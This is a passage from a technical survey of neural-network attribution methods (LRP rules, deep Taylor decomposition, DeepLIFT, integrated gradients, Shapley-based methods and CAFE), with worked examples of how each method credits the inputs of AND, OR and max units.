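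For pixels with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ, the zB rule (B for "box", the range of allowed values) measures how far each pixel is from the value that would have lowered the unit most:

qᵢₖ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢₖ⁺ + (hᵢ − xᵢ)wᵢₖ⁻

Rᵢ = Σₖ qᵢₖ / Σᵢ qᵢₖ · Rₖ

A pixel with a positive weight gets credit for being bright, and a pixel with a negative weight gets credit for being dark. No score is negative, and a negative bias receives no relevance. Montavon, Bach and colleagues again added positive biases to the denominator. The simpler flat rule ignores weights and input values and gives each of a unit's n inputs 1/n of the unit's relevance.

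Montavon and colleagues compared the w² and zB rules on a network with 400 hidden units, whose task was to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 placed beside a distractor from 4 to 9. Both rules put most of the relevance on the target digit and conserved the total. Both also produced blurred heatmaps, but the zB heatmaps covered the whole digit and lined up well with its strokes, while the w² heatmaps did not line up fully.

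### A satisfied AND and an inactive unit

When both inputs to the AND unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) are on, each contributes 1, the bias contributes −1, and the output is 1. The table shows how each rule divides the output of this unit and of an AND unit with ten inputs.

| Rule | Each of two inputs | Bias | Each of ten inputs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 |
| ε = 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
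| γ = 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.36 | −2.57 |
| αβ with (2, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| z+ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

LRP-0 and the αβ rule with constants (2, 1) give the same result for the two-input AND, but this is a coincidence. LRP-0 is equivalent to an αβ rule that sets α = Pₖ/zₖ and β = Nₖ/zₖ separately at each unit k. The two-input AND has P = 2, N = 1 and z = 1, so α = 2 and β = 1. For a ten-input AND, they would be 10 and 9.

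LRP-0 reproduces the double counting of gradient × input, with the bias making up the difference. The z+ rule divides the output equally among the required inputs, so the scores add up to the output without counting the bias. It also avoids the sudden jump at the threshold. When both inputs are 0.51, the unit outputs 0.02, and z+ gives each input 0.01, whereas gradient × input gives each 0.51. The z+ scores don't show that the inputs were needed together, since a unit that averaged its two inputs would also give them one half each.

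A unit that is off passes no relevance down under any of these rules, because it receives none from the layer above. Its share of that layer's relevance is proportional to its own contribution there, aₖ times a weight, and aₖ is zero.

This determines the scores for OR circuit A, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), when both inputs are on. The hidden unit is off, so the constant 1 is the only contribution to the output. LRP-0, γ and z+ all give the constant a score of 1 and the inputs 0. The ε rule gives the constant slightly less than 1, and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives it 2 because no negative contributions offset the doubling.

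The rules already differ before the circuit saturates. At x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.4, the hidden unit is on at 0.3 and contributes −0.3 to the output of 0.7. LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 0.3 and 0.4, as gradient × input did, and so does the (2, 1) rule. But z+ drops the −0.3 at the output, so neither input gets any relevance. The z+ rule gives nothing to an input that works by switching off an inhibitor, however strong the input is. OR circuit B has a hidden unit that contributes positively, so z+ gives each input one half when both inputs are on.

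### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

Two older methods also favour positive signals, but they do not divide relevance into shares. They run the ordinary backward pass and change only the condition under which a signal gets through a ReLU:

- The gradient passes a signal if the unit was active.
- A deconvolutional network passes it if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active.
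- Guided backpropagation passes it only if the signal is positive and the unit was active.

In the example network of the first section, the signals arriving at the three hidden units are 2, 1 and 5, and the third unit is off. All three signals are positive, so guided backpropagation gives the same values as the gradient, 4 and 3. The deconvolutional network also passes the 5 back through the third unit, which subtracts 5 from the first input's value and adds 5 to the second's, giving −1 and 8. The value for x₁ changes sign because of a unit that contributed nothing to the output.

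Both gating methods block the negative signal in OR circuit A, as the previous section described. On the AND unit with both inputs on, all three methods return 1 for each input.

These values do not add up to a defined quantity. Montavon, Bach and colleagues observe that the deconvolutional method gives pixel values no defined meaning beyond forming a pattern people can interpret. Samek and colleagues point out that LRP's γ rule can be read as a gradient biased towards positive values, an idea that also underlies the two gating methods. Guided backpropagation adds the positive and negative signals at a unit and discards the total if it is negative, while z+ discards each negative contribution before adding.

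### Deriving the z+ rule from a Taylor expansion

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive such rules from something more basic than the wish for a clean heatmap. The starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion of a function around a point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃)·(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If x̃ is a root, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the first term is zero, and each remaining term belongs to one input and can serve as its attribution. For an image of a building, a good root would be the same image with only the building blurred out.

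Finding such a root for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Samek and colleagues also warn that a nearby root may be an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged but gets a completely different output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues therefore expand one unit at a time, where the root has a simple formula.

**The function to expand.** Assume that the relevance of unit k is its activation times a positive constant, Rₖ = cₖaₖ. As a function of the activations below, it is then itself a ReLU unit with rescaled weights:

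Rₖ(a) = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖcₖ + bₖcₖ)

**The root point.** Start at the actual activations a and move in some direction v until the unit switches off, so that ã = a − t·v. The pre-activation falls by t·Σⱼ vⱼwⱼₖ along the way and reaches zero when

t = zₖ / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼₖ

**The first-order terms.** The derivative of Rₖ with respect to aⱼ is cₖwⱼₖ, and the distance moved is t·vⱼ. Multiplying them and using cₖzₖ = Rₖ gives the share of input j:

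Rⱼ←ₖ = vⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼₖ · Rₖ

The constant cₖ has dropped out, and the split depends only on the direction v.

The z+ rule uses the search direction vⱼ = aⱼ where the weight is positive and vⱼ = 0 elsewhere. Moving along it reduces the inputs with positive weights and leaves the others unchanged. If the bias is zero or negative, the unit's output must reach zero by the time these inputs do, so a root exists. No activation becomes negative along the way, so the root is also a possible input to the unit. Substituting v into the formula gives aⱼwⱼₖ⁺/Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺, which is the z+ rule.

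For the AND unit at (1, 1), the direction is (1, 1) and t is ½, so the root is (½, ½). The pre-activation there is zero, and the two terms are ½ each.

**The next layer.** The result has the form Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ again, with

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺·(aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺)·cₖ

The same steps apply one layer down if cⱼ is also roughly constant. The tutorial argues that it is, because aⱼ affects cⱼ only through two nested sums that dilute its influence.

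Other choices of the direction v give other proportional rules. Setting v equal to the weights leads to the nearest root and gives the w² rule. Moving each pixel towards its least favourable value gives the zB rule. Samek and colleagues show that, in networks without biases, setting vⱼ to aⱼ for negative weights and to (1 + γ)aⱼ for positive weights gives the γ rule. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that the general αβ rule had no such derivation and derives the rule from game theory.

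The restriction on biases matters because a unit with a positive bias may lack a root among possible activations. For example, ReLU(a + 1) outputs at least 1 for every non-negative a. The tutorial therefore advises training networks with biases held at or below zero. Most existing networks do not meet this condition, so the 2015 paper had to treat positive biases as extra neurons when it explained CaffeNet and GoogleNet.

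### How much the choice of root decides

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, objected to the first step. They say deep Taylor decomposition assumes that a unit's relevance equals its activation, which they argue is true only at the last layer. They also showed that under this assumption the higher-order terms make no difference to the rules, so the approximation is not the problem. But the version above assumes only that relevance is proportional to activation, with a constant that may differ between units, so their objection as it stands does not refute it.

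Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, made the more damaging argument that the theory leaves the choice of root almost unconstrained, even though the root determines the result. The unit ReLU(2a₁ − a₂), which outputs 1 at (1, 1), shows how much freedom this leaves.

| Direction of search | Root | Score of a₁ | Score of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both activations towards zero | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
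| Only a₁ towards zero (z+) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Shortest path (w²) | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

All three roots are possible activations, and all three pairs of scores add up to 1. For any p up to 2, the root (1 − p/2, 2 − p) gives the scores p and 1 − p. Requiring non-negative scores limits p to the range from 0 to 1, but the theory does not determine which value in that range to use. The nearest root would be a natural choice, and it gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead of the z+ result. Montavon, Bach and colleagues searched along a restricted segment because the nearest root can lie outside the permitted domain and is then hard to find.

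The freedom grows when the expansion continues through several layers. Each expansion differentiates the relevance function from the layer above, which contains the position of its root. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the roots stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the recursion reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is gradient × input when the root is zero. They also prove that if the roots move with the activations, the derivative of their position enters the result. With a single input, for example, the derivative of w·(a − ã(a)) is w·(1 − ã′(a)), which can take any value with a suitable choice of ã. They conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

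They also prove that each root must lie in the same linear region of the network as the input, because otherwise the gradient at the root comes from a different linear function. To test this, they built a three-layer network with random weights and non-positive biases and compared gradients at 1,000 random inputs and their roots. No rule they tried kept all of its roots in the same region as the inputs. For the γ rule with γ = 1, the gradients agreed in only 38.7 percent of cases. In 13.85 percent, the root had exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to it removed none of the output to be explained. The search direction they print for the γ rule differs from the one Samek and colleagues use, so these percentages may not apply to the standard version. Testing an untrained network of this size is enough to show that a guarantee fails, which was their purpose, but not to estimate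 how often it fails in trained networks.

Defenders can reply that the practical method expands the simple model Rₖ = cₖaₖ, with cₖ fixed, instead of the full relevance function. The only border that matters for this model is the one where unit k switches off, so the regions of the rest of the network can be ignored. The expansion is exact up to that border.

The reply depends on cₖ being nearly constant, which it is not for AND-like units. Under the z+ rule, the factor that the AND unit passes to each input is proportional to (a₁ + a₂ − 1)/(a₁ + a₂). This ratio is ½ when both inputs are 1, about 0.17 when both are 0.6, and zero at the threshold. In a unit with no bias and only positive weights, the factor is constant. The approximation is therefore good for units that add up their inputs but poor for units that barely meet a joint requirement. The tutorial suggests that wide layers may dilute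 the error, but the derivation sets no limit on it.

A second reply is that strict Taylor expansion does lead back to the gradient, and that this is a reason to depart from strict expansion. Samek and colleagues followed VGG-16's "barbell" score through successive video frames of an athlete lifting a weight, and the gradient changed much faster than the score. They regard LRP as a way of smoothing the gradient within a single backward pass. The tutorial reports a similar comparison, in which a handwritten "2" moved slowly across the image. The classifier's output varied little, but explanations based directly on the gradient jumped, while those from the deep Taylor rules changed fairly smoothly. Smoothness is an advantage for someone reading heatmaps, but it is compatible with many splits, including the flat rule, so it cannot justify z+ in particular.

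The remaining defence is to use deep Taylor decomposition only as a source of candidate rules and judge them by their results. The tutorial already takes this approach in part. It recommends the deep Taylor rules as a default, but if their heatmaps and those from (2, 1) are unsatisfactory, it advises trying a larger set of rules and keeping the one that does best on pixel-flipping. This test removes the highest-scored pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. The case for a rule chosen this way depends on whether pixel-flipping measures the right thing.

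## How do rules with a reference input credit both halves of a conjunction?

The rules in the previous section divide a unit's relevance using only its contributions for the actual input. DeepLIFT instead compares the output for the actual input with the output for a reference input, and divides the difference among the input's features. Each score measures how much a feature's change from its reference value contributed to that difference, which suits features that had to be present together. But in some conjunctions DeepLIFT's simplest rule still gives one feature all the credit, so Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule to correct this.

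### Dividing a change

Let Δ stand for the difference between a unit's activation on the actual input and its activation on the reference. For a target unit t, the contributions C of the units in a layer below must add up to the target's change:

Σᵢ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is conservation applied to changes. A bias has the same value in both runs, so it cancels and gets no share.

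Dividing a contribution by the change in the input gives a multiplier, m(x → t) = C(x → t)/Δx. A multiplier resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole step from the reference instead of a tiny one. Multipliers also follow a chain rule, so a single backward pass can compute all of them:

m(xᵢ → t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ)·m(yⱼ → t)

The local multipliers come from two rules. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, where input i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is wᵢ. The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, such as a ReLU that turns the pre-activation z into the activation a. That input must account for the whole change in a, so its multiplier is Δa/Δz. When Δz is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

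The output of the example network from the first section rises by 9 between the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1).

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation, reference to actual | −1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 0 to −1 |
| Activation, reference to actual | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 0 |
| Rescale multiplier | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

The multiplier of x₁ is the sum, over the three hidden units, of output weight × Rescale multiplier × input weight, which is 2·0.75·1 + 1·1·2 + 0 = 3.5. Since x₁ changed by 2, it gets a score of 7. The multiplier of x₂ is 2·0.75·2 − 1·1·1 + 0 = 2, and x₂ changed by 1, so it gets a score of 2. The scores add up to 9, the full change in the output.

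### A conjunction that Rescale misses

Rescale credits both inputs of the single AND unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), equally. From the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the pre-activation rises by 2 and the activation by 1, so the multiplier is ½ and each input gets ½.

The minimum of two inputs is also an AND when the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network can build it by subtraction:

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

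Suppose x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, with a reference of zero. The ReLU's input and output both differ from their reference values by 1, so the multiplier is 1. The contributions to the ReLU's output are therefore 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so these contributions become −3 and 2. Since x₁ also contributes 3 directly, its total is 0, and the total for x₂ is 2.

All the credit goes to the smaller input, although the output would be zero without the larger one. Gradient × input gives the same scores, because a small change in x₁ has no effect at this point. At (1, 1), where the AND is exactly satisfied, the ReLU's pre-activation equals its reference value, so Rescale uses the derivative instead. The software's choice of 0 or 1 for the slope of a ReLU at zero then determines whether x₁ or x₂ gets the credit.

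Shrikumar and colleagues trace the problem to a dependency inside the ReLU. x₂ can contribute −2 there only because x₁ raises the unit's input. If x₁ were zero, the unit would be off with or without x₂. Rescale doesn't account for this dependency because it applies one multiplier to both contributions.

### RevealCancel

The RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Let z′ be the reference pre-activation, Δz⁺ the sum of the positive contributions to its change and Δz⁻ the sum of the negative ones. For an activation function f, the rule divides the change in activation into two parts:

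Δa⁺ = ½[f(z′ + Δz⁺) − f(z′)] + ½[f(z′ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z′ + Δz⁻)]

Δa⁻ = ½[f(z′ + Δz⁻) − f(z′)] + ½[f(z′ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z′ + Δz⁺)]

The rule calculates Δa⁺ by averaging the effect of adding Δz⁺ before Δz⁻ with the effect of adding it after. It calculates Δa⁻ the same way, with the roles of Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ swapped. The multiplier is Δa⁺/Δz⁺ for inputs with positive contributions and Δa⁻/Δz⁻ for inputs with negative ones.

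In the example, Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −2. The positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 if it is added first. If it is added second, it moves the pre-activation from −2 to 1 and raises the output by only 1, so its average effect is 2. The negative part has no effect if it is added first and lowers the output from 3 to 1 if it is added second, for an average of −1. After the subtraction at the output, x₁ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and x₂ gets −(−1) = 1. For any two non-negative inputs, RevealCancel gives each of them half of the minimum.

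This averaging comes from the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Here the players are inputs. Start with every input at its reference value and switch them to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [f(inputs before i, and i, switched on) − f(inputs before i switched on)]

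The positive and negative parts can be added in two orders, and the two bracketed terms in the formula for Δa⁺ are the changes that the positive part causes in each order. RevealCancel therefore computes the exact Shapley values of the positive and negative parts. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, state this equivalence and add that the rule then passes each part's value back linearly.

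Because of that linear step, individual inputs do not always get their Shapley values. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.6, the AND unit outputs 0.6. Neither input turns the unit on alone, so whichever is added second causes the whole change, and each has a Shapley value of 0.3. But both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel puts them in the same group and divides the 0.6 in proportion to their size, which gives x₁ 0.375 and x₂ 0.225.

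Chen and colleagues compared the rules' attributions with exact Shapley values on the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), using 100 random inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000. Their modified rule, RevealCancel-Mean, came much closer to the exact values than Rescale and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also explains a change from a reference, but it moves all the inputs together. It multiplies each input's change by its average gradient along the straight line from the reference x′ to the input x:

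IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

With one hidden layer, integrated gradients and Rescale give identical scores. Each hidden unit's pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line from the reference to the input, so the average slope of its ReLU is Δa/Δz, which is the Rescale multiplier. In deeper networks, pre-activations can change speed or reverse along the line, so the two methods can differ. The difference is often small in practice. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) cites earlier experiments in which the two methods' scores were very highly correlated, so Rescale could serve as a faster substitute.

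The example network at (2, 1) separates the methods clearly:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Rescale | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| RevealCancel | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Changing either input alone from its reference value raises the output from −1 to 5, and then changing the other raises it to 8, so the two inputs have equal Shapley values. RevealCancel gives the same result because of how it treats h₃, which is off at both the reference and the actual input. Changing only x₂ would turn h₃ on, so RevealCancel credits x₂ with that activation and gives x₁ an opposite contribution for keeping the unit off. Rescale gives h₃ a multiplier of zero, so it passes no attribution through the unit.

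For min(3, 2), the smaller input stays smaller along the whole line, so integrated gradients gives it the full 2. The Shapley values are 1 and 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, compares the two methods on the same function with inputs of 1 and 3 and calls the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

The two results answer different questions. Lowering the larger input from 3 to 2.5 leaves the minimum at 2, which agrees with its score of zero under integrated gradients. Removing it takes the minimum to zero, which supports giving it half the credit. Someone looking for joint requirements wants to know what happens when an input is removed, so the Shapley result is more useful to them.

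Computing the Shapley value exactly also takes much more computation than integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and so 10,000! possible orders in which to switch them on, while integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. They also worry that switching on only some inputs creates images unlike any the network saw in training. RevealCancel limits both problems by considering only two players at each unit and never running the network on a mixed input.

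### Why an even split does not identify the gate

AND and OR produce the same scores when both inputs go from 0 to 1, so credit to both inputs does not show that the function is a conjunction.

| Gate | Change from the input switched on first | Change from the input switched on second | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Integrated gradients gives the same result for the circuits in the second section. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient of AND is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. The gradient of OR is 1 and then 0, so both gradients average ½. Rescale and RevealCancel also give ½ to each input, for the AND unit and for both OR circuits.

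No adjustment to these rules could avoid the equal split. The two inputs play identical roles in each gate, and the output rises by 1 in both cases. Any method that gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles, and whose scores add up to the change in output, must give each input ½.

The even split gives each input the same score in AND and OR, so the scores don't show that the inputs' joint effect is positive in AND and negative in OR. For binary inputs, AND equals x₁x₂, and OR equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. According to *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), DeepSHAP gives each input its individual effect plus an equal share of each joint effect it takes part in. In AND, the inputs have no individual effects and share a joint effect of 1, so each gets ½. In OR, each input has an individual effect of 1 and gets half of a joint effect of −1,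 so each again gets ½.

### Chaining local Shapley values

DeepSHAP extends the Shapley approach to a whole network without trying every order of its inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced it as a way to combine exact Shapley values for small components. The method works as follows:

- It breaks the network into components simple enough to solve exactly, such as a weighted sum, a ReLU or a maximum.
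- It computes the Shapley value of each input to each component, and divides it by the change in that input to get a multiplier.
- It combines the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule.

The Shapley value of an input to a weighted sum is wᵢΔxᵢ, and that of the only input to a ReLU is the whole change in activation. The Linear and Rescale rules assign these same values, so DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT give the same attributions for these components. For a maximum over M inputs, sorting the values first reduces the number of steps needed to compute the Shapley values from order M·2ᴹ to order M².

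Exact Shapley values for each component do not guarantee exact values for the network. If DeepSHAP treats the subtraction and the ReLU inside min(3, 2) as separate components, it computes exact values for each but gives the inputs scores of 0 and 2, while the network's Shapley values are 1 and 1. The error arises because the ReLU receives only the single number x₁ − x₂, and DeepSHAP then distributes the ReLU's whole change linearly between the two inputs, even though each input's effect on the ReLU depends on the other. RevealCancel avoids the error here by treating the subtraction and the ReLU as one component with two players.

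The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators of Shapley values. It also describes an alternative, DASP, which passes probability distributions through the network. DASP had lower bias than DeepLIFT in an empirical study, but according to Chen and colleagues it needs many more model evaluations than DeepSHAP.

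### The DeepLIFT experiments

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues tested their rules on simulated DNA, where they could build a conjunction into the labels. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the binding patterns, or motifs, of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A small convolutional network learned three labels for each sequence: whether it contained both motifs, whether it contained the GATA1 motif, and whether it contained the TAL1 motif.

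The label for both motifs is a logical AND, so a good attribution for that output should credit both motifs, and more so when they occur together. The researchers found the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the attribution scores on each match.

Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale on every layer sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less for the AND label, even though both motifs were present. Neither DeepLIFT with RevealCancel nor guided backpropagation multiplied by the input did this, but guided backpropagation failed in other ways. It credited TAL1 for the label that depended only on GATA1, and for the AND label it scored TAL1 about the same whether or not GATA1 was present.

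The best version used RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and kept Rescale in the two convolutional layers. Using RevealCancel everywhere produced noisier scores. The researchers suggest that this is because convolutional units act as motif detectors, and weak input to a detector that does not fire may be only a chance resemblance to the motif. Rescale passes nothing through a unit whose activation has not changed, whereas RevealCancel may, because it accounts for what the positive contributions would have done without the negative ones.

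RevealCancel's noise and its credit for conjunctions both come from passing contributions through ReLUs that are off. In min(2, 3), the ReLU is off at both the reference and the actual input. Rescale passes nothing through it and gives x₁ the full 2. RevealCancel passes 1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, which produces the even split at the output. If the 2 and the 3 were random fluctuations at a motif detector, RevealCancel would pass them back in the same way. Choosing between the rules layer by layer therefore means guessing which inactive units hold meaningful information.

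In a test on handwritten digits, using RevealCancel in every layer worked best. The task was to change one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing up to 157 pixels, or 20 percent of the image. Each method ranked the pixels by how much more they contributed to the original digit's score than to the target's. Over 1,000 test images, erasing the pixels ranked highest by RevealCancel shifted the network's output further towards the target than using the other backward methods' rankings. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which the researchers took as a sign that saturation and threshold jumps were uncommon in this network.

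The DNA task gives better evidence about conjunctions than the digit task, because nobody knows which joint requirements the digit network had learned. Even in the DNA task, the researchers knew only that the label required both motifs, and they assumed that the trained network used both when they judged the scores. The digit task also suits methods with an all-zero reference, because erasing a pixel sets it back to zero.

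Later work has done little to test RevealCancel. The DeepLIFT software adopted the mixed arrangement as its default, according to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. But Chen and colleagues relied mainly on Rescale and called for more evaluation of RevealCancel. A later DeepSHAP paper, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), also used Rescale for deep networks.

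### Choosing the reference

An input that equals its reference value has Δx = 0 and normally gets a score of zero, however the network uses it. Black pixels therefore normally get no credit when the reference is all zeros. Chen and colleagues saw this in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. DeepLIFT with a zero reference gave low scores to dark regions. Averaging the scores over 1,000 randomly chosen references restored credit to dark regions where it made sense.

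With several references, the order of averaging matters. The original DeepSHAP averaged the references and used the result as a single reference. Chen and colleagues prove that the correct Shapley values for a set of references come from computing scores against each reference and then averaging the scores. Suppose the actual input to the AND unit is (1, 1) and the references are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each input scores ½ against (0, 0) and 0 against (1, 1), for an average of ¼. The two averages sum to ½, which is the difference between the output of 1 and the average reference output of ½. Averaging the references first would give (½, ½), where the unit outputs 0, and each input would get ½.

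The right reference can also depend on the purpose. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of a 67-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. His age and sex accounted for most of the predicted risk when the reference was the general population, but neither mattered much when it was other men over 60. A doctor would probably want the 
second comparison.

Choosing a reference is harder for layers inside a network. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on using integrated gradients between hidden layers, considers using each layer's average activation. But a layer's average activation usually differs from what it would output if the layer below were at its average, so the scores would not add up from one layer to the next. DeepLIFT avoids this by running one reference input through the whole network, though that input still has to be chosen.

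### Inputs that cancel

RevealCancel can still return zeros for inputs that the network used. The XNOR circuit from the first section, 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), outputs 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the first ReLU gives x₁ a share of ½ and x₂ a share of −½, and the second does the reverse. The shares cancel, so both inputs score zero, as *CAFE* points out.

The exact Shapley values are zero too. Whichever input is switched on first lowers the output by 1, and the second raises it by 1, so each input's average effect is zero. The problem therefore comes from using one signed number for an input that has effects in both directions, not from RevealCancel's approximation.

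*CAFE* addresses this with a method of the same name, which keeps separate positive and negative scores for every input and for the biases. At a ReLU with a reference of zero, let P be the total of the positive contributions and N the total size of the negative ones. If the unit is active, the method passes P and −N. If the unit is inactive, it passes cP and −cP, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Cancelled effects disappear when c = 0 and count in full when c = 1. For XNOR at (1, 1), the method with c = 1 gives each input a positive score of 1 and a negative score of −1, and gives the bias 1. Adding an input's two scores together would give zero again.

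*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops the method further and illustrates it with a unit that estimates heart attack risk, ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). Chest pain (x₁) raises the estimate, and pain that worsens with breathing (x₂) lowers it. When both are present, the unit outputs zero.

| Rule | Chest pain | Worse with breathing |
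|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, Rescale | 0 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| CAFE with c = 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

RevealCancel gives chest pain a score of 0.45, its exact Shapley value, which averages the effect of chest pain with and without the other symptom. Critics say this underestimates cancelled effects, since chest pain alone would have produced 0.9. The disagreement is about whether a score should describe an input's typical effect or the full effect that another input suppressed.

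A rule that reveals conflicts doesn't necessarily credit both halves of a conjunction. For min(3, 2), CAFE gives x₁ scores of +3 and −3 and x₂ a score of +2, whatever the value of c. The two scores for x₁ show that it took part, but they cancel when added, which leaves 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, as under Rescale.

Dejl and colleagues estimated how common conflicts are by counting inactive units with non-zero inputs in networks trained on tabular data. On average, these were 49 percent of units in plain feedforward networks and 30 percent in transformers. The count probably overstates the number of conflicts because, as they describe it, it would include units whose contributions are all negative, which have no positive effect to cancel.

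*CAFE* tested attribution methods on synthetic data in which some features cancelled the effects of others, and derived the expected scores from how the data was generated. In the smallest ReLU setting, the typical error was 3.19 for Rescale, 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 0.35 for CAFE with c = 1. On real data, c = 0.5 worked better. Dejl and colleagues measured how badly each method's scores predicted the effect of changing the inputs. For large changes on a home-loan dataset, the error was 36.30 for Rescale, 31.80 for sampled Shapley values and 30.23 for CAFE. On a German credit dataset, CAFE did no better than gradient × input. The synthetic comparison left out RevealCancel, the closest existing rule, because its only implementation ran on an outdated version of TensorFlow, so CAFE's gain over it is unknown.

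## How should credit be divided among alternatives?

When any one of several inputs is enough to produce a unit's output, removing one may not change that output, even though the unit needed at least one of them. Rules for dividing credit among these inputs differ because they make different assumptions about what a replaceable input contributed.

The simplest unit of this kind is a maximum, which equals OR when its inputs are 0 or 1. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to pass importance back through the maxima in image classifiers, other than by following the gradient.

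### Five ways to split a maximum

Suppose a unit outputs max(3, 2) = 3. All five rules below conserve relevance, but they divide the 3 differently.

| Rule | Share of input j | Score of the 3 | Score of the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1 if largest, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Proportional | aⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢ | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Max-take-most, stiffness β = 1 | exp(βaⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βaᵢ) | 2.19 | 0.81 |
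| Equal shares | 1/n | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, reference zero | average rise over all orders | 2 | 1 |

**Winner-take-all**, which the gradient and the original LRP both follow, gives all the credit to the input whose value the unit passed on. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) applies it to a text classifier. The rule can mislead when alternatives are nearly tied. If a classifier takes a maximum over positions in a text and a decisive phrase occurs twice, only the occurrence with the slightly higher activation gets credit.

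**Proportional sharing** credits each alternative according to how strongly it was present, whether or not it won. **Max-take-most** credits each alternative according to how close it came to winning, and the stiffness β sets how sharply credit drops with distance behind the winner.

**Equal shares** give every input in the pool the same credit. This makes most sense when there is no particular example to explain. *NISP* (2017), a method for choosing which units to prune from a network, spreads importance evenly over the positions in a pooling window, so the shares depend on the window's size and spacing but not on the activations.

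**The Shapley value** credits each input with the average amount it adds to the maximum, taken over all orders of switching the inputs on. If the 3 is switched on first, it adds 3 and the 2 adds nothing. If the 2 is switched on first, it adds 2 and the 3 adds 1.

Winner-take-all, proportional sharing and the Shapley value all give an alternative all the credit when it is the only one present, as in max(1, 0). Equal sharing gives half the credit to the absent alternative, and max-take-most with β = 1 gives it 0.27.

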